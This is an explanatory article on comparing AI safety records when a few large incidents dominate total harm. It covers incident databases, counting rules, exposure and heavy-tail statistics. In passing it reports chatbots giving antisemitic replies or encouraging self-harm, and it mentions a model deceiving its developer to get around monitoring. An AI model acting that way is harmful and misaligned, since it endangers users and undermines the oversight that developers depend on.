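# Comparing AI safety records between periods when a few incidents cause most of the harm

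## What a safety record measures, and how one incident can decide it

A safety record is an account of the harm that a technology, company or industry caused over a stated period, usually relative to how much people used it. Airlines publish such records every year, and insurers keep them for each kind of policy they sell. Developers, insurers and regulators now compile them for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to compare this year with last year or a new model with the one it replaced. When the later figure is lower, people usually conclude that safety has improved.

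That conclusion is reasonable if the harm comes from many incidents of roughly similar size, but much weaker if a few incidents cause most of it, because the total for a period then depends largely on whether one of those few happened during it. War deaths and some kinds of insurance claims follow this pattern. AI harm may well follow it too, since one fault in a widely used system can affect many people at once.

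### Exposure, frequency and severity

An incident here is an event in which an AI system is implicated in harm, recorded under a stated counting rule. The rule has to be stated because AI incident databases do not all count incidents the same way. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven, conversations or users. Frequency is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Severity is the size of the harm in one incident, measured in deaths, people affected or money. Total loss is the sum of the severities of all incidents in the period.

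Most of these terms come from insurance. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for actuaries, work through a case with 2,000,000 units of exposure, 100,000 claims and $300 million of losses. Frequency is then 5 percent, mean severity is $3,000, and the loss per unit of exposure is 5 percent of $3,000, or $150. Multiplying back up gives the total:

total loss = exposure × frequency × mean severity

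This is plain arithmetic and holds for any past period. The expected loss is something else. It is the long-run average loss per period that the underlying process would produce if it ran on unchanged, and nobody observes it directly. It has a formula of the same shape:

expected loss = exposure × expected frequency × expected severity

*Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook by Edward Frees and other actuaries, derives average total harm as the average number of incidents times their average severity. The derivation assumes that all severities come from the same distribution and do not depend on how many incidents occur. If a flaw both causes more incidents and makes each one worse, this product underestimates the average total harm.

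The same book gives a formula for how much the total varies from period to period. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the variance of the total equals the expected number of incidents times the mean of the squared severity. Because severity is squared, an incident 100 times the size of another adds 10,000 times as much to the variance.

At a public insurance pool in Wisconsin that covers the buildings of towns, counties and school districts, claims per policyholder barely moved between 2009 and 2010, from 1.219 to 1.241, but average severity rose from $4,572 to $20,452. *Loss Data Analytics* attributes the jump to a single claim of about $12.9 million, which explains most of the increase but not all of it. The book averages severity over all 1,110 policyholders, counting those without a claim as zero, so the claim added about $11,600 to the 2010 figure.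 Without it, the average would have been about $8,800, still nearly double the year before. A premium based on 2010 alone would have been far higher than one based on 2009 alone, even though the pool exists to keep local governments' premiums steady.

### Three meanings of "safer"

"Safety has improved" can mean that incidents are rarer per unit of use, that the typical incident is milder (as measured by median severity), or that the expected loss is lower. People switch between these claims without noticing, even though evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

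In the made-up figures below, each replacement is better than the old system in exactly one sense and worse in the other two. Each row gives long-run averages per million uses. The old system produces 99 incidents of $1,000 and one of $1 million.

| System | Incidents | Median severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system: 99 at $1,000, 1 at $1 million | 100 | $1,000 | $1,099,000 |
| Fewer incidents: 48 at $2,000, 2 at $1 million | 50 | $2,000 | $2,096,000 |
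| Milder typical incident: 118 at $500, 2 at $1 million | 120 | $500 | $2,059,000 |
| Lower expected loss: 120 at $2,000 | 120 | $2,000 | $240,000 |

Airline statistics for 2025 show this kind of disagreement, with flying becoming safer by accident frequency but deadlier by death toll. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reported that the accident rate fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per million flights and the number of accidents from 54 to 51, while deaths on board rose from 244 to 394. Deaths per accident rose from about 4.5 to 7.7. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* attributes the rise in deaths largely to two major accidents, which are too few to show whether the expected number of deaths rose or fell. IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, similarly said in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* that flying is now so safe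 that one accident among nearly 40 million flights moves the global figures.

The choice of base year also affects the comparison. IATA counted 42 accidents in 2023, one of them fatal, against eight fatal accidents in 2025, so both counts look worse when 2023 is the base year. Walsh prefers to compare longer periods, with one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Five years of flights give a steadier figure than one year, and a count of fatal accidents does not depend on how many people were aboard.

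In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic called its model Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned it had released, meaning roughly that the model's behaviour follows its developer's intentions most closely. In the same passage, it judged that the model also likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The LessWrong post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reproduces the passage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains that a more capable model can do more harm if it fails. Anthropic compares the model to a careful, seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in greater danger than a careless novice would. These are judgements about future harm and are not based on loss data, but they follow the same logic as the second row in the table, where failures are rarer and the expected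 loss is higher.

### Heavy tails

A severity distribution has a heavy tail when very large incidents are common enough to make up much of the total. The usual model is a power law, in which, for large x,

P(severity > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The exponent α is the tail index. Doubling the threshold x divides the share of incidents above it by 2^α. With α = 3, one eighth as many incidents exceed $2 million as exceed $1 million; with α = 1, half as many do. The smaller α is, the more of the total harm comes from the largest incidents. Insurance mathematicians often write the exponent −α as −1/ξ, so that α = 1/ξ, as in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025). They also multiply the power of x by a slowly varying factor, which lets the law hold for large losses without fitting the small ones.

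*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two random people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If two random people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. Similarly, when losses have a heavy tail, one incident usually causes nearly all of the loss in a very bad year.

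If the power law holds exactly from some smallest loss L upward, the mean severity is αL/(α − 1). That is 1.5L at α = 3, 3L at α = 1.5 and 11L at α = 1.1, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. At α = 1 or below, the mean is infinite. The average loss then keeps rising as the record gets longer instead of settling, and two periods can't be compared by their expected losses because neither is finite.

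The variance is already infinite at α = 2 or below, because it depends on squared severity. Between 1 and 2 an expected loss exists, but an analyst can't use the usual standard error, which assumes a finite variance, to judge how far a sample average may lie from it. A short record will also usually make the process look milder than it is, because most observations fall below the true mean. Taleb puts the share at 92 percent for the power law behind the "80/20 rule" (20 percent of Italians own 80 percent of the land).

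Some insured losses fall in this range. Albrecher and Beirlant reproduce an analysis of large marine liability claims in which ξ is between 0.8 and 1.1, so α is between about 0.9 and 1.25. A distribution with α in that range has infinite variance, and its mean may also be infinite.

No real loss is infinite. Insurance policies have limits, a flood cannot destroy more than the buildings in its path, and no incident can kill more people than are alive. Any such ceiling makes both the mean and the variance finite, but a ceiling far above every loss in the record has almost no effect on the record. If α = 1 and losses start at $1,000 and cannot exceed $1 billion, the mean is about $13,800. In half of all samples of 20 incidents, though, the largest loss is below about $29,000, and losses above that level supply three quarters of the mean.

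A lower ceiling can show up in the data. Albrecher and Beirlant plot annual flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013 as a share of the value of the building stock. The points follow a power-law line at first, then bend away from it among the 15 largest. The fitted ceiling is 0.28 percent of building value. An analyst can then include the ceiling in the model. Without such evidence, knowing that the mean is finite is of little practical help.

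### Two years with 20 incidents each

A made-up AI service has one million uses and 20 incidents in each of two years. Nineteen of the incidents cost the same in both years. In thousands of dollars, they cost 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 13, for a total of $90,000. The remaining incident cost $910,000 in the first year and $10,000 in the second.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
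|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 20 | 20 | none |
| Median severity | $4,000 | $4,000 | none |
| Mean severity | $50,000 | $5,000 | −90% |
| Total loss | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | −90% |
| Total without the year's largest incident | $90,000 | $87,000 | −3% |

The developer could truthfully announce that losses fell by 90 percent. It could add that the average loss per incident also fell by 90 percent, but this is not separate evidence, because the number of incidents did not change. Both declines come from a single event that made up 91 percent of the first year's losses. If the two years had come in the opposite order, losses would have risen tenfold.

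The count and the median are steadier because they don't depend on the size of the largest incident, so they can't show that nothing changed. Both would be the same if that incident had cost $910 million instead of $910,000. The developer may have found and fixed the fault behind it, in which case the expected loss fell a long way and neither measure would show it.

The other possibility is that the process stayed the same. Suppose one incident in 40 is very large, which is the proportion over the two years combined. A year with 20 incidents then has a 60 percent chance of having no very large ones. In about 24 percent of pairs of such years, the first year will have at least one and the second none, and in another 24 percent the reverse will happen. So about half of such comparisons would show a dramatic change in total loss even though safety had not changed.

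Pooling the two years gives an average loss of $550,000 a year, which is not close to either year's total. This average is probably a better guide to the expected loss than either total, but it also depends heavily on one event. That event accounts for 83 percent of the pooled loss and 99.8 percent of the sum of squared severities used to calculate the variance. A third year would change the estimate substantially, whether or not it included another such incident.

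Wars pose an equivalent problem. Taleb argues that a decline in war deaths from the previous year or decade gives no scientific ground for saying that violence has dropped, while a single observation may be enough to say that it has risen. The asymmetry is real, because a heavy-tailed process produces quiet periods most of the time. But the claim about a rise needs qualifying. One huge incident proves that the process can produce losses of that size, and it may force a higher estimate of the expected loss, but it does not show that the process got worse between the two periods.

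Anyone judging a comparison should first apply the same counting rule and measure of exposure to both periods, then check what share of each total comes from the largest incidents and whether the result holds without them. They should next calculate how large a difference chance alone could produce, adjust for large losses and for losses that appear late, and test frequency and severity separately. If there are too few past losses to do this, the judgement has to rely on near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), tests and scenarios.

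## Deciding what counts as one incident and how much use to divide by

Insurers count the claims that customers file, and airlines count accidents under an agreed definition, but most AI incidents come to light only because a journalist writes about them. Several organisations count incidents from those articles. They find, merge and date incidents differently, so their totals can differ widely even for the same months.

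### How the main databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Each entry gives the date of the event and the dates of the articles about it. By spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, mostly articles they happened to come across. The incident count therefore depends partly on what a fairly small group of people read. It also includes some events that nearly caused harm, because the AIID defines these as incidents too.

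The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software groups news articles in many languages into clusters, which large language models then sort into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could have caused harm), and unrelated news. In spring 2026, AIM listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that appears a week after the first may become a second entry for the same event. Mengesha and colleagues also found that many entries were composite stories, meaning articles about a general pattern rather than one event.

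The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an LLM to grade the AIID's entries, so it is not a third count. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 types of harm, each with five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic. One incident can be graded under several types, so adding the totals for each type counts some incidents more than once.

These grades are uncertain. In a pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently graded ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several LLMs matched the experts' eventual consensus at least as closely as the experts had matched each other, though the experts' own agreement was weak. MIT plans to regrade the whole database with a different model and revised instructions. Comparisons of severity between two years should use grades from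 the same run, because a change of model could otherwise be mistaken for a change in harm.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the AIID's count as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The annual count had stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. Because one month in AIM can exceed a whole year in the AIID, a comparison that takes its two periods from different databases is invalid.

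There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports grading 1,600 AIID incidents, but subtracting an earlier total from this would not give a figure for 2026, because editors keep adding incidents from past years. A partial-year count can establish a rise if it already exceeds the previous year's total, but it can't establish a fall, since more incidents may follow. For example, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the AIID's count for the ten months to October 2025 had already passed the total for 2024.

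The mix of incidents has changed too. According to MIT's *Incident Timeline*, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If the total grows because of deepfake scams, the increase is a poor measure of whether chatbots or driverless cars have become more dangerous.

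### One incident or ten thousand

In July 2025, shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Stanford HAI describes this as one incident, but an analyst could instead count each harmful reply or each person who saw one. The field has not settled when an incident ends or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

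How an analyst counts incidents determines whether harm appears as frequency or as severity. Suppose a faulty update to a shopping assistant overcharges 10,000 customers by $100 each. An analyst could record this as one incident of $1 million or, counting each customer separately, as 10,000 incidents of $100. The total loss is the same, but the second record seems to have no large incidents.

Counting these losses as separate incidents also makes the yearly loss seem far more predictable than it is. If such a fault occurs once a year on average, the variance formula for independent incidents gives a standard deviation of $1 million for the yearly loss. The same formula gives only $10,000 if the losses are counted as 10,000 separate incidents a year. The smaller figure is wrong because a single update caused all the losses, so they were not independent. It is therefore usually better, when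 comparing periods, to treat everything that follows from one fault as one incident and record the number of people affected as its severity.

Definitions of an incident also differ. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that happened. California's law on frontier AI also covers some events that only raise the risk of harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Catching more of these deceptions would worsen a developer's record under California's definition but not under the EU's.

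### Why more reports need not mean more harm

Even with a fixed definition, a database holds only the incidents that somebody noticed, linked to AI and made public. A raw count is therefore a product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × frequency × share of incidents recorded

The 55 percent rise in the AIID's incident count could reflect many combinations of changes in use, in the share of incidents recorded, and in the frequency of incidents per unit of use. If use doubled and the recorded share stayed the same, frequency fell by 22 percent. If use grew by 20 percent and the recorded share by 30 percent, frequency hardly changed.

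The share of incidents that gets recorded can change quickly. A US law passed in 2024 required online platforms to report child sex trafficking to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) gives 8,480 such reports from platforms in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the increase to the law and regards the later figure as more realistic.

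NCMEC's figures on AI show how a single company can dominate a trend. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page lists 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold rise from 2024 to 2025. But NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* attributes more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned its AI training data for child sexual abuse material and reported the matches. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), Amazon removed the material before training.

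Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies ticked the single "Generative AI" checkbox on NCMEC's form for several different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 reports with that label. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, and that its deliberately broad scan produced many false matches. For about six months, journalists and legislators had taken the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

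Reports still rose with Amazon left out. NCMEC's categories for the remaining 2025 reports add up to about 330,000, or five times the total for 2024. But this calculation removes Amazon only from 2025. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them had the AI label, reports from everyone else rose about ninefold. Part of this five- to ninefold rise may come from wider use of AI or from better detection.

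Legal pressure can also reduce the share of incidents that get recorded. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are reluctant to document AI harms because plaintiffs could obtain the records and use them in court. McGregor founded the AIID and for eight years has watched companies decline to contribute to it. If lawsuits make developers more secretive, recorded incidents could fall while harm stays the same or grows.

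### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these factors by estimating harm and exposure independently for two periods. They begin with a four-part question that specifies the Subject at risk, the Opportunity for harm, the Risk event to count and the Timeframe. In their main case, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, the opportunity is a user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

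They first searched the incident databases for a lower bound. An LLM found two matching AIID entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Nearly all of the 2025 harms came from two composite entries. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Under their own procedure, the tool should give no trend if either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had only two.

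AIM had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and composite stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Because so few of these conversations ever reach the news, the authors then estimated the number from other data:

1. They combined ChatGPT's user numbers with its US share and its share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
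2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations, they took the share of undesired responses to be 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

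The same question therefore has very different answers depending on what one counts.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | about 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| Separate cases among the AIM entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
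| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The paper classifies the trend as "Mitigating", its term for rising exposure with falling harm per unit of exposure. It gives the change in harm per exposure as "3/1.7 = 0.55". The fraction is inverted, but the result is nearly right, since 1.7 divided by 3 is 0.57 and the unrounded estimates give 0.56.

The published weights are 58.6 percent for "Mitigating", 31.6 percent for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "Escalating", where harm per exposure rises. These weights rest on rough assumptions that each harm estimate is probably within a factor of 2 of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. If changes of less than about 5 percent are treated as unclassifiable, those assumptions alone give about 82 percent for "Mitigating", 14 percent for "Escalating" and 4 percent for "Unclassifiable". The published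 weights presumably include another rule that moves cases into "Unclassifiable". Either way, "Mitigating" is about six times as likely as "Escalating".

Whether the estimated harm per conversation rises or falls depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures for undesired responses. The estimate applies the same 0.15 percent to both years, so that number doesn't affect the trend. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. If the others had stayed at 60 percent and had 40 percent of users throughout 2025, the overall share of undesired responses would still have fallen, to about 44 percent. A more serious weakness is that the estimate uses one company's tests of its own models, on conversations chosen to be difficult, to represent millions of ordinary conversations.

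Whether total harm rose or fell also depends on the periods compared. According to the paper's inputs, US users had about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 a week in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The yearly total still rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025 because usage grew quickly in early 2025, before the better models arrived.

Finally, the estimate measures only frequency. It counts a conversation that ended in a death the same as one in which the chatbot gave a weak answer and nothing followed. It is decent evidence that harmful responses became rarer per conversation, but it provides no information about whether the worst outcomes also became rarer.

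### Driverless cars: late reports and press coverage

Driverless cars are a useful test because news reports about them can be compared with an official record. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared this record with 75 AIID incidents involving automated vehicles from July 2014 to February 2025.

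The average delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, but a few very late reports account for much of that. On the curve fitted to the delays, half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, and about 12 percent take more than a year.

Delays like these make the most recent period look safer than it was. Suppose nothing changes over two calendar years, and an analyst compares them at the end of the following January. Incidents from the first year have had at least 13 months to reach the database, but some from the second have had only one month. If first reports followed the fitted curve, the second year would show about 11 percent fewer incidents than the first. Delays also differ between types of incident. For deepfakes since 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day. Insurers have the same problem with late claims and correct for it using the pattern of past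 delays.

Late reports do not explain why the two car records differ. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly numbers of AIID incidents and Californian collisions had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 would mean they moved together exactly. Shifting one series by two months raised this to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. When each month was sorted into a phase, such as "Rapid Expansion", the two records gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

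Press coverage partly explains why the two records differ. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the state record then dropped to almost none, while the AIID count rose a little because journalists were writing about the company. The AIID also includes incidents involving Teslas under human supervision and some events outside California, so the two records would not match even if reporting were perfect.

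Abraham and colleagues also weighted each incident by severity, giving 1 point for Negligible, 3 for Minor, 10 for Substantial and 50 for Severe. The weighted series rose over time. If there were no underlying trend, chance would produce one at least this strong about 8 percent of the time (p = 0.078). The researchers suggest that incidents may be shifting towards higher impact.

This is weak evidence because only three of the 75 incidents were Substantial and none was Severe. One of the three involved a navigation app during a wildfire, and another was an allegation that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software. The third was the Cruise crash, which the list of severe cases dates to January 2023, nine months too early.

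The grades measure national security impact, as the authors acknowledge, and fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 did not rate as Severe. The upward trend is based on 75 incidents, but a rough recalculation suggests that giving those two crashes 50 points each would turn it into a downward one, since both happened in the first half of the period.

### What to divide by

Mengesha and colleagues also studied driverless cars, using crashes that companies must report to the US road safety regulator. Most involved property damage but no injuries. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from an estimated 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

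The crash numbers come from an official source, although several companies may report the same crash. The mileage for 2025 is much less certain. It is estimated by taking the miles announced by Waymo, the largest operator, and scaling them up using Waymo's share of the industry. That share is the average of two figures, 49 percent of miles and 68 percent of crash reports. The share of crash reports is a poor measure of exposure, because a company with safer cars would have a smaller share of crashes than of miles. Using 49 percent alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68 percent, about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell with either figure, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

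The incidents also have to come from the use they are divided by. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 AIID incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and got 1.67 per million miles. Some of the incidents happened outside California, so the figure is not a true rate for any place. The downward trend they found in this measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.274).

Many AI products have several reasonable measures of exposure, which can show different trends. Suppose a chatbot's incidents rise from 100 to 150 while its users increase from 10 million to 12 million and its conversations from 1 billion to 3 billion. Incidents per million users rise by 25 percent, while incidents per billion conversations fall by half. Conversations are the better measure if each one carries its own chance of harm, but users are better if harm builds up over a long relationship with the chatbot,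 as some of the lawsuits over suicides allege. A regulator concerned with the burden on the public would also want the total number of incidents, because it rises if use grows faster than the rate falls.

Exposure is even harder to measure for deliberate misuse. For fraud, the natural measure is the number of attempts, but attackers don't publish that and failed attempts rarely reach the news. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Abraham and colleagues divided deepfake incidents by a measure based on how many people had bookmarked eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Bookmarks track interest in the tools, not how often people use them to deceive anyone. MIT classifies about half of all AIID incidents as intentional, so this problem affects a large part of the record.

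### Rules to fix before comparing

An analyst who chooses the counting rules after seeing the totals can usually find a set that gives the preferred answer. It is better to write down five things first:

1. The unit. State who or what is at risk, which event counts as harm, and whether allegations and near misses qualify. The four-part question from Mengesha and colleagues is a good template.
2. Batches. Treat all harm from one fault as one incident and record how many people it affected. If the fault returns after the developer has announced a fix, count a new incident. Use articles about general patterns only to find individual events.
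3. The date. Assign each incident to the period in which the harm first occurred. A lawsuit filed in 2026 over a death in 2024 belongs to 2024.
4. The cut-off for late reports. Give both periods the same time to fill up, for example by comparing 2024 incidents known by June 2025 with 2025 incidents known by June 2026. This requires dated copies of the database, because the current version mixes old and new additions. The LLM tool that Mengesha and colleagues built waits three months after a period ends. That is probably long enough for most deepfakes, but on the delay curve for cars about a quarter of reports take longer than three months.
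5. The exposure. Choose a measure that covers the same systems, places and dates as the incidents, and name a second one in advance. If the two disagree about the direction of the trend, report both.

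## Checking how much of the total the largest incidents make up

After applying the same counting rules to both periods, an analyst can check how much of each total comes from the largest incidents. Analysts commonly use five checks, ranging from a simple division to an estimate of the tail index α. The examples below use the made-up service from earlier. Its first year had 19 incidents that cost between $1,000 and $13,000 each and one that cost $910,000, and its second year had no large incident.

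### The largest incident's share of the total

share of the largest = largest severity ÷ total loss

This gives 91 percent for the first year and 13 percent for the second. Both figures need a benchmark, because the largest of a few incidents always makes up a sizeable share of the total. If severities follow an exponential distribution, a standard model without a heavy tail, the largest of n incidents makes up on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ n of the total. That is 46 percent for 5 incidents, 18 percent for 20 and 1.4 percent for 500. A share of 46 percent is therefore unremarkable in a record of 5 incidents but strong evidence of a heavy tail in a record of 500.

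With a very heavy tail, the share stays high however long the record gets. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, a paper motivated by wireless networks, sets out the known results. One of them, from Bingham and Teugels, is that for α below 1 the expected ratio of the total to the largest incident tends to a fixed number:

E(total ÷ largest) → 1/(1 − α)

As the number of incidents grows, the average ratio of total harm to the harm from the worst incident approaches 2 at α = 0.5, about 3.3 at α = 0.7 and 10 at α = 0.9. At α = 0.7, a million incidents together cause on average only about 3.3 times as much harm as the worst one. The worst one's average share of the total is about 45 percent, going by Nguyen's formula for the distribution of the ratio. This is higher than 1/3.3, or 30 percent, because the average of an inverse exceeds the inverse of an average.

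For α above 1, the mean is finite and the share falls to zero, in the long run in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), which can be very slow. Ten times as many incidents cut the share by a little more than half at α = 1.5, but by only about a fifth at α = 1.1.

*Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021) proves that, for every α below 2, one incident usually causes nearly all of an exceptionally large total. After a year of record harm, an analyst should therefore look for one huge incident before concluding that safety worsened generally.

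The largest incident's share can mislead when there are two huge incidents. If the 19 small incidents had come with two of $500,000, each of the two would have made up only 46 percent of the total, but together they would have made up 92 percent. The combined shares of the largest two, three and five incidents are therefore worth calculating too.

### Why a record understates the share of the extremes

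For longer records, analysts often calculate the share of total harm caused by the top 1 percent of incidents. In an exact power law with tail exponent α, the top fraction q contributes q^((α − 1)/α) of the expected total, so at α = 1.1 the top 1 percent contribute 66 percent. Taleb and Douady (2014) simulated samples from this distribution in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*. The top 1 percent had an average share of 41 percent in samples of 1,000 observations, and 61 percent even in samples of 100 million.

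Part of the reason is that most samples contain none of the rarest and largest values. But the gap would remain even in an average over many samples, including the few that contain those values, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. Suppose the top incidents account for $40 of a $100 total. Adding a $100 incident raises their share to 70 percent, while adding a $1,000 incident instead raises it to about 95 percent. The second incident is ten times larger but adds less than twice as much to the share. The few samples with enormous incidents therefore raise the average too little to offset the low shares in the many samples without them.

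The measured share of harm from the largest incidents tends to rise as a record grows, even if the process causing the incidents stays the same. Taleb and Douady warn that this creates the illusion of a structural change. If one year has 200 incidents and the next has 1,000, harm will usually look more concentrated in the second. A simple remedy is to draw random sets of 200 incidents from the larger year and compare their shares with the smaller year's. Averaging the shares of several short periods doesn't help, because the average is lower than the share in the pooled data.

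Taleb and Douady recommend estimating α first and then calculating the share from the formula. This removes one bias but leaves another, because the share is very sensitive to α. The top 1 percent contribute 22 percent of the total if α is 1.5, but an average of 30 percent if α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, even though those values also average 1.5.

### The running maximum-to-sum ratio

This check recalculates the largest incident's share each time a new incident arrives, using severities raised to a power p:

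R(n, p) = largest X^p among the first n incidents ÷ sum of X^p over the first n incidents

According to Cooke and Nieboer's *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2011), the ratio tends to zero as n grows if the mean of X^p is finite. Setting p = 1 tests whether the mean severity is finite, and p = 2 tests whether the variance is. A ratio that stays well above zero in a long record suggests that the mean or variance is infinite.

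Suppose the $910,000 incident was the last of the 20 in the service's first year. With p = 1, the ratio is 14 percent after 19 incidents, 91 percent after 20, and 83 percent at the end of the second year. With p = 2, the 20th incident raises the ratio from 26 percent to 99.9 percent, and it hardly changes afterward. If losses after the first year stayed at $100,000 a year, the p = 1 ratio would take another 81 years to fall to 10 percent.

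The ratio is most misleading before the first large incident, when a smoothly falling curve looks like proof that the tail is light. Its path also depends on the order of the incidents. Cooke and Nieboer show a similar problem with the running average of property damage from US natural disasters between 2000 and 2008. The average rose, either because damage was growing or because the underlying distribution had an infinite mean. When they shuffled the records randomly, the curves looked quite different. Shuffling AI incidents is useful too, because if the ratio behaves unusually only in the true order, severity may have changed over time.

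### The log-log plot of exceedances

For each severity x in the record, the analyst calculates the share of incidents larger than x and plots it against x, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. If a power law holds from a smallest loss L upward, then

log P(severity > x) = α log L − α log x

so the points fall on a straight line with slope −α. In real data the line usually begins only above some threshold, which the plot can help to locate.

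Other distributions also look straight. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) plots 500 random numbers from a lognormal distribution, one whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The 118 values above 2 seem to lie on a line, although this distribution has a fairly light tail. Its top 1 percent contribute only about 9 percent of the total, compared with 66 percent for a power law with α = 1.1. One clue is that all the values lie between 0 and 30, since a power law with a small α usually produces a much wider range.

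Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found that drawing the line by least squares can also give substantially wrong values of α. Even when the value is right, the fit doesn't show whether the data follow a power law. They recommend estimating α by maximum likelihood, testing the fit and comparing it with alternatives. When they did this for quantities that earlier researchers had thought followed power laws, they found that only some were consistent with one.

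### The mean excess plot

The mean excess is the average amount by which incidents above a threshold u exceed it:

e(u) = sum of (X − u) over incidents above u ÷ number of incidents above u

The mean excess is the average amount by which incidents above a threshold u exceed it. For an exponential distribution, the mean excess is the same at every threshold. For a power law with α above 1, it is u/(α − 1), so incidents that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. Plotted against u, this is a line with slope 1/(α − 1), so a slope of 2 means α = 1.5.

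In the service's first year, the mean excess is $133,000 above a threshold of $5,000 and $301,000 above $10,000, which looks like a very heavy tail. Without the largest incident, the figures are $4,000 and $2,000. The right-hand end of the plot always depends on a few of the largest incidents, so analysts often ignore the 5 to 10 highest thresholds, which leaves few points to interpret in a small record.

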